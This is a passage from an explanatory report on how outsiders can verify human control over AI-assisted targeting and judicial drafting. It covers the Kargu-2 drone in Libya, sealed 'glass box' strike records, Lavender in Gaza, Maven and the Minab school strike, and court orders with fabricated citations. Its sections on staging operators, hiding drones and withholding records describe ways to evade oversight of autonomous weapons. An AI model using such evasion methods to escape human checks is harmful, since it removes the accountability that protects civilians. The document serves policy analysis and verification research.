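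The panel also listed the Kargu-2 among Turkey's embargo violations, gave 27 May 2020 as the date it was identified, and included a one-page annex on the weapon. Who or what had chosen the targets hardly mattered to the embargo case, because supplying the drone was itself a violation. Neither the passage nor the list cites a flight log, recovered software or an operator's account.

Specialists therefore read the same two paragraphs differently. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), treated them as an account of Kargu-2 drones striking a retreating column. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, called it a "possible use" and noted that the panel had not said for certain that the weapons killed anyone. Rešlová's teaching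 case for the Red Cross, *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reprints an article in which Kallenborn said that the panel "heavily implies" autonomous attack. In the same article, Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that the drone could work that way, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

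Turkey denied the accusation. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes Ismail Demir, then head of the country's defense industry agency: "In our system, issuing the final order works very clearly." But Demir was describing the Turkish armed forces' procedures, and the panel had attributed the offensive to Libyan government forces with Turkish advisers. According to Kallenborn, Demir also acknowledged that Turkish drones could use the technology. The EurAsian Times reported that STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said the drone relies on an operator pressing a button.

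STM's advertising suggested otherwise. The company had promoted the Kargu-2's onboard machine learning as effective against vehicles and people. In a video STM (2025) showed at an Istanbul arms fair, six Kargus detect a mock enemy vehicle and a group of personnel, then automatically split up, with three diving at each target. STM has also called a recent version with a radio-seeking sensor "fully autonomous". These promotions are weak evidence about the software used in Libya in 2020. A manufacturer has reason to exaggerate autonomy to buyers and play it down to diplomats.

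Any records that could settle the question were held by the forces that flew the drones, and nobody had the power to demand them. A Kargu-2 that hits its target also destroys most of the evidence it carries. Even a complete log might not end the argument, because people disagree about which loitering munitions count as autonomous weapons. Israel's Harpy, developed in the 1980s, can circle for hours and then dive on any enemy radar it detects. People still disagree about whether to call it a "killer robot", even though how it works is well known.

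### What the clues can prove

Wreckage in Ukraine has provided better evidence. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published a list of components from the V2U, a Russian attack drone that had appeared around Sumy. They included a small Chinese-made computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module designed to run AI software. The directorate concluded that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself.

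This is stronger than the Libyan evidence because other investigators can look for the same physical parts in other wrecks. But the directorate belongs to one side in the war, and the computer shows only what the drone could do. An operator could still have chosen the target in a particular attack.

Kallenborn wants investigators to combine several kinds of clue, including reaction speed. If a drone fires a tenth of a second after a soldier steps out from behind a wall, no remote operator can have seen the soldier and responded. Outsiders can use this clue only if they know when the target came into the drone's view, which usually takes sensors close to the fighting. Even when the drone fires that quickly, a person may have made the decision earlier, for example by ordering it to attack anything that came out from behind the wall. As with nuclear exercises, a slow response is only weak evidence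 of human control.

The **number of drones per operator** is a similar test. Suppose 20 operators control 200 drones, and all the drones hit separate moving targets within ten seconds. Each operator would have had one second per target, too little for a considered choice. But operators are harder for outsiders to count than drones, because they may be many miles away. Drones that follow preset GPS routes can also look like a coordinated swarm even when people have chosen every destination. Kallenborn therefore suggests watching whether the drones adapt to events, which drones on preset routes would not do.

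**Wreckage** is plentiful, and organizations such as Conflict Armament Research already trace weapon parts to their suppliers. Investigators can recover software too, though encryption or a self-destruct device may prevent it. They often have reference copies of the software for commercial drones but seldom for military ones. The drones that survive best are those that missed, crashed or never attacked, so the sample is skewed. *Drone Forensics*, from the NATO-accredited air power center JAPCC, advises analysts to examine the remote controller and mobile device as well as the drone, but in a war these usually stay on the operator's side.

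Specialists disagree about how much a missing AI chip reveals. Kallenborn says that an AI chip doesn't prove that a weapon is autonomous but that its absence would be strong evidence against autonomy. Mittelsteadt (2021) warns in *AI Verification*, the CSET report on inspecting machines for AI, that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. That caution seems right, because the Harpy found its own targets decades before anyone made AI chips for drones. Detecting a radar signal, as the Harpy does, takes far less computing than recognizing a truck, so a missing chip is better evidence against autonomous attacks on people or vehicles than against autonomy in general.

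A drone with no **radio link** could not have received an operator's commands by radio in flight, so Kallenborn considers this strong evidence that it operated autonomously. But both sides in Ukraine fly drones that a person steers through a trailing fiber-optic cable, without a radio. A person may also have programmed the target's coordinates before takeoff. As Gubrud (2014) explains in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, finding a radio proves even less, because a drone that can receive orders may also be able to attack without them.

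**Flight logs** come closest to showing what happened in a particular attack. They may include video, altitude and, on some drones, when the software switched from manual to automatic control. But a log can record a "fire" command without recording whether a person or another computer sent it. Whoever recovers the drone is often an enemy of the side that flew it, so other governments would want proof that nobody had altered the files.

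Intercepted orders, training manuals and purchasing records can support these clues. Together they might justify a confident accusation against a large program, such as one that routinely sent out swarms with no operators, but they would rarely settle a dispute about one drone's strike on one truck.

### Sealing a record of each strike

Gubrud and Altmann, both physicists, proposed a way to settle such disputes. They accept that outsiders may never be able to confirm that a drone lacks an autonomous mode. Under their scheme, a state would instead have to show that a person controlled each attack. A treaty would create an international body to check the evidence, much as inspectors check compliance with the ban on chemical weapons. The original paper and Altmann's 2024 version describe these steps:

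1. The operator and the commander unlock the control console with physical keys that carry their personal codes. The console records the video on the operator's screen, a view of the operator's hands and every command. The stretch from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the command to fire is the engagement record, which the state keeps.
2. A device called a **glass box** seals this record. It computes a cryptographic hash of the record, so that any later change would show, and stores the hash with the time of the command. The name "glass box" refers to the device's public design, which lets every government check what it does.
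3. The drone has its own recorder and glass box. The box detects the shot or missile launch, notes the time and stores a hash of the drone's data.
4. Immediately after the attack, the console's glass box sends its hash and time stamp to the one on the drone. The copy there shows that the drone was in contact with that console.
5. Inspectors collect the hashes during periodic visits or over a secure connection. They can't reconstruct the video from them.
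6. Months later, when the information is no longer useful to an enemy, the inspectors ask for the original record of a particular strike. They may choose it at random or because something looked suspicious. They compute the hash again and compare it with the one they hold.

Gubrud and Altmann say that a leak of the stored hashes would give an enemy no useful intelligence. This is a little optimistic, since the time stamps would show when and how often a force had attacked.

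Suppose an operator fires a missile at a truck from a reusable drone. The glass boxes might store the following, with the hashes shortened:

| Time | Event | What the glass boxes store |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:31 | The operator selects the truck on the screen | Nothing yet |
| 14:02:38 | The operator gives the command to fire | Console: the time, 14:02:38 |
| 14:02:39 | The drone launches the missile | Drone: the time, 14:02:39, and hash b904… of its own data |
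| 14:02:41 | The console seals its record and sends the hash to the drone | Console and drone: hash 7c1e…, with the time 14:02:38 |

Nine months later, the inspectors ask for the record, and the army hands over the video and commands. If these produce the hash 7c1e…, nobody has edited them since the strike. The inspectors can then watch the operator select the truck and fire seven seconds later.

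If the drone had launched its missile at 14:02:36, the command at 14:02:38 could not have caused the launch, and the army would have to explain the difference. The two clocks therefore have to agree closely, because an error of two seconds here could make a compliant strike look like a violation.

Random checks would make repeated cheating risky. If one strike in every hundred had no human command, a random sample of 100 records would include at least one such strike 63% of the time, and a sample of 300 would do so 95% of the time. Such checks help only if inspectors can recognize a violation in the record.

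### Ways to cheat the seal

An army could **stage the operator** by putting a soldier at the console during the attack to press a button whenever the software gave a prompt. The hash would match, the time stamps would be in the right order and the video would show a real hand on the control. Because the glass box seals the record, the army couldn't easily add a fake operator months later, but the hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since then, not that the original scene was genuine. Inspectors might notice if the soldier always pressed the button at the same interval after the prompt. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and Altmann wrote in 2024 that researchers still had to study cheating systematically.

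**A person who approves without looking** is even harder to detect, because nothing in the scene is fake. Inspectors would be in much the same position as an outsider reading the log of the judge's nine-second approval, except that they would also see what was on the operator's screen.

Gubrud and Altmann would address part of this problem with rules requiring the operator to take one deliberate action to select the target when there was any ambiguity, and another to fire. The commander would need enough information to tell soldiers from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Inspectors could check whether the operator took both actions and what information was on the screen, but not whether anyone had thought about the decision.

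An army might also leave **a weapon out of the register**. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, but an unregistered drone would have no glass box and would send the inspectors nothing. Wreckage would be more useful in this case, because an armed drone without a glass box would be evidence of a violation even if investigators couldn't tell who had chosen its target. Altmann expects the equipment to cost little compared with the weapons, which is reasonable for large reusable aircraft. Registering and inspecting a million cheap drones during a war would be much harder.

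A drone that destroys itself in the attack would leave no glass box to inspect, so Altmann suggests that it send its data to the control station just before impact, and that the station compute both hashes. This removes one of the scheme's main protections, because the second record no longer comes from a separate device that the inspectors can examine. An army that controlled the station's software might be able to invent the drone's data as well. This weakness affects loitering munitions like the Kargu-2, the type of weapon in the best-known dispute.

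Finally, the state could **refuse to hand over the record**, perhaps claiming that a missile had destroyed the console. The inspectors would know from the hash that a record had existed, but not what it contained. A treaty could count every refusal as a violation, but that would also punish some states that kept their pledge. A record that proves human control also identifies the operator and the commander, and it may reveal how good the drone's cameras are. If the operator and commander bombed a clinic by mistake, their government might rather be suspected of using an autonomous weapon than hand over evidence for a war crimes trial.

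These problems make the scheme better at clearing an honest state than at convicting a dishonest one. Gubrud argued in 2014 that the risk of discovery should be enough to deter governments from using fully autonomous weapons. This is most plausible for governments that expect to need other countries' trust after the war, and much less plausible for one that expects to have won the war before anyone asks for a record.

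### Inspecting only part of the drone

Mittelsteadt proposes inspecting only the subsystems that AI must not control, such as weapon release, which would catch some violations before an attack. These subsystems would form a **verification zone** open to inspectors. Inspectors would have no access to secret or irrelevant parts, such as the operating system and fuel management, and would have to assume that these **quarantine zones** contained AI.

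The inspectors would then trace the source of every instruction that could reach the weapon. If a "fire" command could come from a quarantine zone, the drone would fail inspection. A small program called a checkpoint could block such commands. For example, it could let navigation software in a quarantine zone send target coordinates but reject any order to fire from that software. Inspectors would need to read only the checkpoint's short code instead of the entire system's, although manufacturers would probably need to redesign their drones first.

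Like any check made in advance, this inspection would show only that software on the drone couldn't fire the weapon that day. Comparing hashes of the code on later visits might reveal a change but wouldn't prevent it.

Two other gaps are harder to close. A "fire" command may reach the drone by radio from a ground station, where software could have generated it, so inspectors would need to examine the station too. A loitering munition attacks by flying into the target rather than releasing a missile, so a checkpoint that accepted coordinates from navigation software might already have allowed the attack. The verification zone would have to include the guidance and image-recognition systems, which are probably among the parts a government most wants to keep secret.

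Mittelsteadt doesn't expect any method to stop a determined cheat, and instead borrows a standard from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted verification to reveal a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. Sealed records would often fail that standard, since inspectors might wait a year to open them. Inspections could meet it in peacetime, but once a war began, the owner could change the code faster than inspectors could return.

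### What the Pentagon has to tell Congress

The United States has no treaty of this kind, but Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires checks inside the Pentagon. Under the January 2023 version, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for urgent military need, but lawyers must still examine the weapon.

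The directive also requires testers to evaluate a system again after changes to how it operates, including changes that result from machine learning. This is a sensible way to handle software updates, but the Pentagon checks its own work, and the directive doesn't require it to publish the results.

Many weapons never go through the senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, as well as some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. The first exemption depends on what counts as selecting. Gubrud and Altmann criticized the 2012 version for leaving unclear whether an operator could just say "Go" if the software had found only one group of possible targets. A drone that needed one quick click for each attack might count as semi-autonomous and avoid the review. Outsiders who saw no approval for it couldn't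 tell whether the Pentagon had judged it exempt or ignored its own rules.

Congress has gradually required the Pentagon to report more. The defense act for fiscal 2024 requires it to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive. The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for fiscal 2026 requires notice of waivers. A committee member can therefore ask why the deputy secretary skipped a review and threaten to withhold money if the answer is poor. The public and foreign governments have no right to see what the Pentagon sends to the committees.

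The reports cover types of weapon and don't show who chose the target in a particular strike. The Senate committee's draft bill of June 2026 would require target-selection records, which would come closer to showing this. Outsiders would find these records much more convincing if someone other than the Pentagon held a hash of each one.

### Verification in the UN talks

Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block negotiations on a binding rule. In April 2024, Altmann counted more than 100 states in favor of such a rule and ten against. By then the talks had produced only non-binding guidelines, agreed in 2019, which do not provide for inspections. In 2023 the members asked their expert group to draft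 elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026. They did not specify whether it would be binding, and they did not ask for a verification system.

Altmann was struck by how small a part verification had played in these talks compared with earlier arms negotiations. Supporters of a ban may have had a tactical reason to avoid the subject, since governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for opposing arms control. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", but recommended work on technical means of verification.

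A ban might have some effect without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the ban on blinding lasers, which has no compliance measures. But Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control succeeds most often with weapons of little military value, and that states usually hold back because they fear rivals will respond in kind. Autonomous drones could be very valuable, and a rival can't respond to a violation it hasn't noticed.

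Altmann suggests starting before any treaty exists. Researchers could test glass boxes in simulations, and governments could then try them together, as Britain and Norway did with methods for verifying the dismantling of nuclear warheads. A trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm that a video released by a government was the same one the government had sealed on the day of the strike. A government accused as Turkey was in 2021 could then release a record along with its denial. If the drone had destroyed itself, however, the record would come entirely from the government's own control station.

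## Target-selection software in Gaza and Iran: what outsiders learned and how

Target-selection software proposes or ranks people or places to attack, and a person decides whether to order the attack. An autonomous drone picks its target in the air, seconds before it attacks, but this software is used earlier, usually in an office, so the weapon may be an ordinary bomb or cruise missile with no AI in it.

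The American version, the Maven Smart System, comes from the data company Palantir. It combines data from many sources, identifies the most important targets and helps choose weapons to attack them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging items on one screen, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

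A promise that "a human decides" is formally kept as long as someone approves the result. If software proposes 200 sites to attack, an officer who approves the whole list with one click has formally kept the promise, just like one who studies each site for an hour. People in a hurry tend to accept a machine's advice, so approval doesn't show that the officer's judgment made any difference. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior reviews for autonomous weapons, but not for software that advises a person.

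### Lavender

The most detailed public account of such approvals is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call. It is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. All six had served in the Gaza war that began in October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

Officers told +972 Magazine that a program called Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the officers said the army relied on it almost completely. According to The Conversation, the magazine also reported on the programs Habsora, which proposed buildings to bomb, and Where's Daddy?, which alerted the army when a marked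 person came home.

The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists. It didn't require them to examine the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why the program had chosen someone. One officer told Abraham that he normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

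The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names from Lavender's lists by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then authorized wide use of the lists. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. But outsiders have never seen the sample or the standard the checkers used to decide who was a militant.

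In its reply, the army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine every target independently. Both accounts include a human step between the software's output and the strike, but the officers were describing what they and their colleagues did rather than what the rules required.

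Later reporting has supported parts of Abraham's account. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the Guardian, so the newspaper's stories that week were not independent confirmation. But the Guardian soon obtained a video of a February 2023 talk in which an Israeli intelligence commander described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members by their similarity to known ones. The video is hard to reconcile with the army's denial, although the commander also insisted that people made the decisions. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued at the start of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, close to what Abraham's sources had said. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed. It has not released records that would confirm or refute the 20-second reviews or the 10% error rate.

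Testimony like this can reveal whether an officer was really considering the target, which the log of a 20-second approval can't. The six officers were also admitting to conduct that reflected badly on them, which makes them easier to believe than someone issuing a denial. But six people may not be typical of a large army, and they were describing a general practice, so a family in Gaza can't learn from them how long anyone spent on the strike that hit its house.

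### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, two American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media reported 182 dead, according to Egypt Independent.

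Outsiders learned about the strike itself quickly. New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026) describes how a journalist following Iranian channels on the messaging app Telegram knew of it within an hour of starting to look. Within about a week, Human Rights Watch (2026) had analyzed 14 videos and photographs from the scene and about 40 satellite images. Amnesty International (2026) compared older images and found that by October 2016 new walls had separated the school building from a neighboring compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. Video showed a Tomahawk missile hitting the compound on the day of the strike, and experts matched photographs of fragments to the same weapon. Just Security pointed out that the United States was the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks.

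From this evidence, outsiders could identify the weapon and, in effect, the country that fired it, but not how the school had got onto a target list. Almost everything they have learned about that came from unnamed insiders. On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry had blamed US forces working from outdated data. Two officials also described the findings to The Intercept, which noted that they contradicted President Trump, who had at first blamed Iran.

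An analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but investigators found that the note was in a system with no link to the targeting database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings had appeared in the Pentagon's software for developing targets.

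In September, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly blamed old intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's Maven system. People involved in the review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard site, and that Maven had recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said some staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. EconoTimes notes that Bloomberg described the software as informing a human decision and didn't report that it had ordered the attack.

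Insiders had given Semafor a different account in March, blaming people and not AI. The two versions may both be right. If a database wrongly lists a school as a naval base, Maven can pass the mistake to an officer, who can then approve the target. But sources who want to protect either the software or the staff have reason to blame the other. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). This doesn't contradict the claim that Maven recommended the school, since software that repeats a bad record may be working as designed.

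Futurism reported that the officials who spoke to the New York Times called the bombing "human error" regardless of how the military had selected the target. If every mistaken strike is a human error by definition, the military could never break a promise that humans decide, no matter how little its officers did.

A mistaken strike doesn't prove that a pledge was broken either. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, compares Minab with the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988, when the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, killed 290 people without any help from AI. Conversely, if an officer approves a strike on a real missile store without reading the file, human judgment has played no part, but outsiders have no reason to ask about it. American forces hit about 13,000 targets in the first month of the war, and most of the questions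 about how officers had used Maven concerned the one strike that killed more than a hundred children. Outsiders are therefore more likely to learn about disasters from leaks than about broken pledges.

No officer's name, approval time or log entry from the Minab decision has become public. A person very probably approved the strike, since even the accounts most critical of Maven describe a human decision process. But outsiders have only officials' word for this, and even less evidence of whether that person had a real chance to notice the school.

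The table shows how each main fact became public and which of the four levels of confirmation it reached. For Gaza, the delay runs from the start of the war in October 2023, except for the talk, where it runs from the day of the talk.

| What outsiders learned | Channel | Delay | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gaza:** Israeli rules require analysts to examine each target | Army's reply to journalists | Six months | A rule exists |
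| Israeli intelligence used machine learning to find militants | Leaked video of a talk | 14 months | The procedure has a place for a person, on the speaker's word |
| Officers approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds | Six anonymous insiders | Six months | Evidence that judgment often had little effect, but not for any identified strike |
| **Iran:** missiles hit a school in Minab | Eyewitness videos | Hours | None; this concerns the strike, not the decision |
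| Walls had separated the school from the base since 2016 | Satellite images | Days to weeks | None |
| US forces had used outdated target data | Officials describing an unpublished inquiry | 11 days | None; this shows a mistake, not who made the decision |
| Officials ignored warnings to recheck old intelligence | Three anonymous sources | Four months | Suggests that people acted, but doesn't show who approved this target |
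| Maven recommended the site and some staff trusted it too much | People involved in the internal review | About seven months | The procedure had a place for a person; some evidence that judgment had little effect |

Secrecy accounts for most of the delay in the Iranian case. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. In April, investigators sent their findings to Central Command, which runs US operations in the region. An official said the wait since then was due to the need to examine failures that went back years, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. Bloomberg's sources said in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the 3 November midterm elections. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them.

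### Suppliers as outsiders

Anthropic makes Claude, one of the AI models inside Maven. Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cites a March report in the Wall Street Journal that Central Command had used Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification in the Iran strikes. Three months later, when a television interviewer asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the Minab strike, he said "we don't know exactly how these models were used" (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used*, 2026).

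Amodei also said he thought the military had followed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objected that he couldn't know this without knowing how officers had used the model. The objection is sound, because although Anthropic could know that the military had such a rule, and perhaps that Maven had a step for human approval, Amodei, like the public, had no way to confirm that anyone took that step for the school, let alone took it seriously.

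Anthropic did have its own rule, refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. But the rule would not have covered Minab if an officer approved the target, and Amodei's answer suggests that it gave Anthropic no access to records of how the military used the model. Without such records, a company can object to a forbidden use only if someone else reveals it.

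OpenAI, which agreed terms with the Pentagon on the evening before the war began, said it had secured something closer to a check. The contract language it published bars the military from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would run the models on cloud servers with its own safety filters, which would let it verify compliance. Such filters could catch a request to guide a weapon. They would be much less useful for target selection, because they can examine an officer's requests and the model's answers, but not whether the officer thinks before approving a strike. The limit also depends on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change.

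A third supplier's role became public through a federal lawsuit. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the administration disclosed its use of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, while defending a Musk data center in the suit. The government volunteered this because it helped its argument, so the case provides little evidence of what a court could make an unwilling government disclose.

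Palantir is probably better placed than any of these companies, since it built the screens officers work on. But it has a $1.3 billion Pentagon contract to protect, and secrecy rules would almost certainly stop it from publishing what it knew.

### Who could demand the logs

A drone's wreckage may contain a computer that helped choose the target, but a Tomahawk fragment from Minab can't show who put the school on a target list, because that happened earlier and somewhere else. The useful evidence would be the military's computer records of which database entry Maven relied on, when it recommended the site, who opened the file, how long they looked at it and who approved it. A sealed record like the one Gubrud and Altmann proposed for drones would have to start with the approval of the target, because the choice has usually been made by the time a crew fires the missile.

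Military investigators can obtain these logs, but they report to the organization they are investigating. Their access may also be limited. CNN reported that, as of early July, the Pentagon had not requested a review from the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose outdated data reportedly led to the mistake.

Congress is the outsider with the most power. According to Air Force Times, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether it had used Maven to identify the school as a target, and 46 Democratic senators had sent a similar request days earlier. The Pentagon can ignore a letter more easily than a subpoena, but the majority party normally decides whether a committee issues a subpoena, and the Democrats were in the minority. Congress can also withhold money. *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (Associated Press, 2026) describes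 an attempt in June to withhold Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports another demand in July, and Representative Jason Crow asked in October for a release date. The Pentagon had still not published the report by late November.

Iranian families have little chance of getting the records through American courts. Federal law excludes most claims for damages arising from combat or events abroad, and judges often accept the government's arguments for keeping military information secret. The UN mission couldn't force the Pentagon to hand over its records either. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that the mission still found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Investigators can reach a view on whether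 an attack was lawful without learning whether a person or a program picked the target.

Israel's military lawyers could examine Lavender's records, and Israeli courts could order the army to produce them. The International Criminal Court is investigating crimes in Gaza, but Israel rejects its authority and the court has no police force to seize the records.

All of these bodies also need the military to have kept usable records. If the US Senate committee's draft bill of June 2026 becomes law, a committee investigating another strike like the one on Minab will at least have target-selection records to ask for.

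## Court rulings: how AI-drafted orders were found out

A court ruling, unlike an air strike, usually comes with published reasons that the losing side can read and challenge. Under court guidance in many countries, judges should remain the decision-makers when they use AI, but outsiders have caught several courts issuing AI-generated text that nobody had properly checked. The best-documented cases are two orders that US federal judges withdrew in July 2025.

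### Two orders and the explanations for them

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. His opinion contained quotations that did not appear in the decisions it cited, and it described motions to dismiss as denied when courts had granted them, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. CorMedix's lawyers sent the judge a list of the errors on 22 July. Wu reports in *Federal judges using AI filed court orders with false quotes, fake names* that lawyers in another class action had by then submitted the opinion to support their own case.

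On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal court in southern Mississippi issued the second order, which temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges. The order named 11 plaintiffs who were not parties to the case and quoted four phrases that were not in the law. It also cited sworn statements from four people who, an appeals court later wrote, "may not even exist" (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). Mississippi's lawyers pointed out the errors two days after the order.

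Both judges removed the faulty texts from the public docket. Neals withdrew his opinion on 23 July, and the court said only that it had issued the opinion in error. The ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?* reports that an anonymous source told Reuters a temporary assistant had used AI for the research. In late August, Neals issued a corrected opinion that again refused to dismiss the lawsuit.

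Wingate replaced his order with a corrected version, also dated 20 July. The state asked him to put the original back on the docket, marked as superseded, but he refused and called the errors "clerical". The public could still read the original only because the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a later motion.

On 6 October Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges. He asked whether they or their staff had used generative AI and urged them to restore the original orders. Both replied within about two weeks, through the office that administers the federal courts. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or telling anyone. His chambers had banned such use, but only verbally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the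 order from information on the docket. He said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm facts, not an error in legal reasoning.

Both judges said that staff had docketed an early draft by mistake, before the usual reviews. Neither explained how an unreviewed draft could go out in a judge's name, and neither released the AI tool's answers. Their admissions show that AI contributed to the text, but not how far each judge had made up his own mind by then. Neals reached the same result in August, which may mean that the draft reflected his view all along, but he also had an obvious reason not to reverse himself.

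On 22 October 2026, the federal appeals court for the region threw out a later injunction Wingate had issued against the same law and ordered the case reassigned to another judge. The panel found that even the corrected version of his first order cited a nonexistent case, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*. The news site Mississippi Today had questioned that citation in July 2025. Wingate's explanation, that two drafts were mixed up, can't account for a false citation in the corrected order, so either the false case got past his review process or he skipped the review again.

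*Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the appeals judges called themselves "lucky" that the state had filed a copy of the original order. Even they relied on Wingate's own letter to learn how the errors had arisen.

### Why these errors came to light

A false citation is unusually good evidence because anyone with access to a legal database can look up the case in a few minutes. CorMedix and the state of Mississippi had just lost, and their lawyers checked the citations. They didn't need to suspect AI to do this, and the letter from CorMedix's lawyers did not mention it, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

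Finding the errors did not reveal their cause. When the parties asked Wingate to explain them, he said only that they were "clerical". Grassley got an admission by request, without a subpoena. He chaired a committee with power over legislation on the courts, and a judge who ignored him risked a hearing. The Democrats who asked the Pentagon about the school in Minab were in the minority and lacked that leverage.

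Many litigants could not have done what CorMedix and Mississippi did. In a Senate speech that October, Grassley said he feared the truth might never have emerged if the victim had been poor or had no lawyer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*. People without lawyers bring a large share of some courts' cases, so a housing court, for example, could make the same mistake hundreds of times before making it against a party with a law firm to catch it.

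By Judge Neals's account, an intern hid their use of ChatGPT from him, so he, like an outsider, did not know that his chambers had broken its own rule. A judge who sincerely promises that people write the court's opinions may therefore be wrong.

The errors were also the only clue that AI had drafted the orders. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, told the ABA Journal before the admissions that she was "almost certain" AI was responsible, because she had never heard of a judge or clerk inventing a case name or a quotation.

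Accurate drafts can't be rare. FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* quotes a Perplexity spokesperson who gave the tool's error rate that day as 1.84%. The figure is the company's own, and it is unclear what it measures. But if 1.84% of statements were wrong, each independently of the others, a draft with 50 checkable statements would have about a 40% chance of containing no errors, even without review. Models have improved since, and most drafts get some review.

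The judges' remedies will make these telltale errors even rarer. In Wingate's chambers, a second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff print each cited case from a legal database and attach it to the final version. These checks sensibly protect litigants from false citations, but they would also remove the kind of errors that exposed the first order, whether or not the judge had thought about the case.

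### How other cases came out

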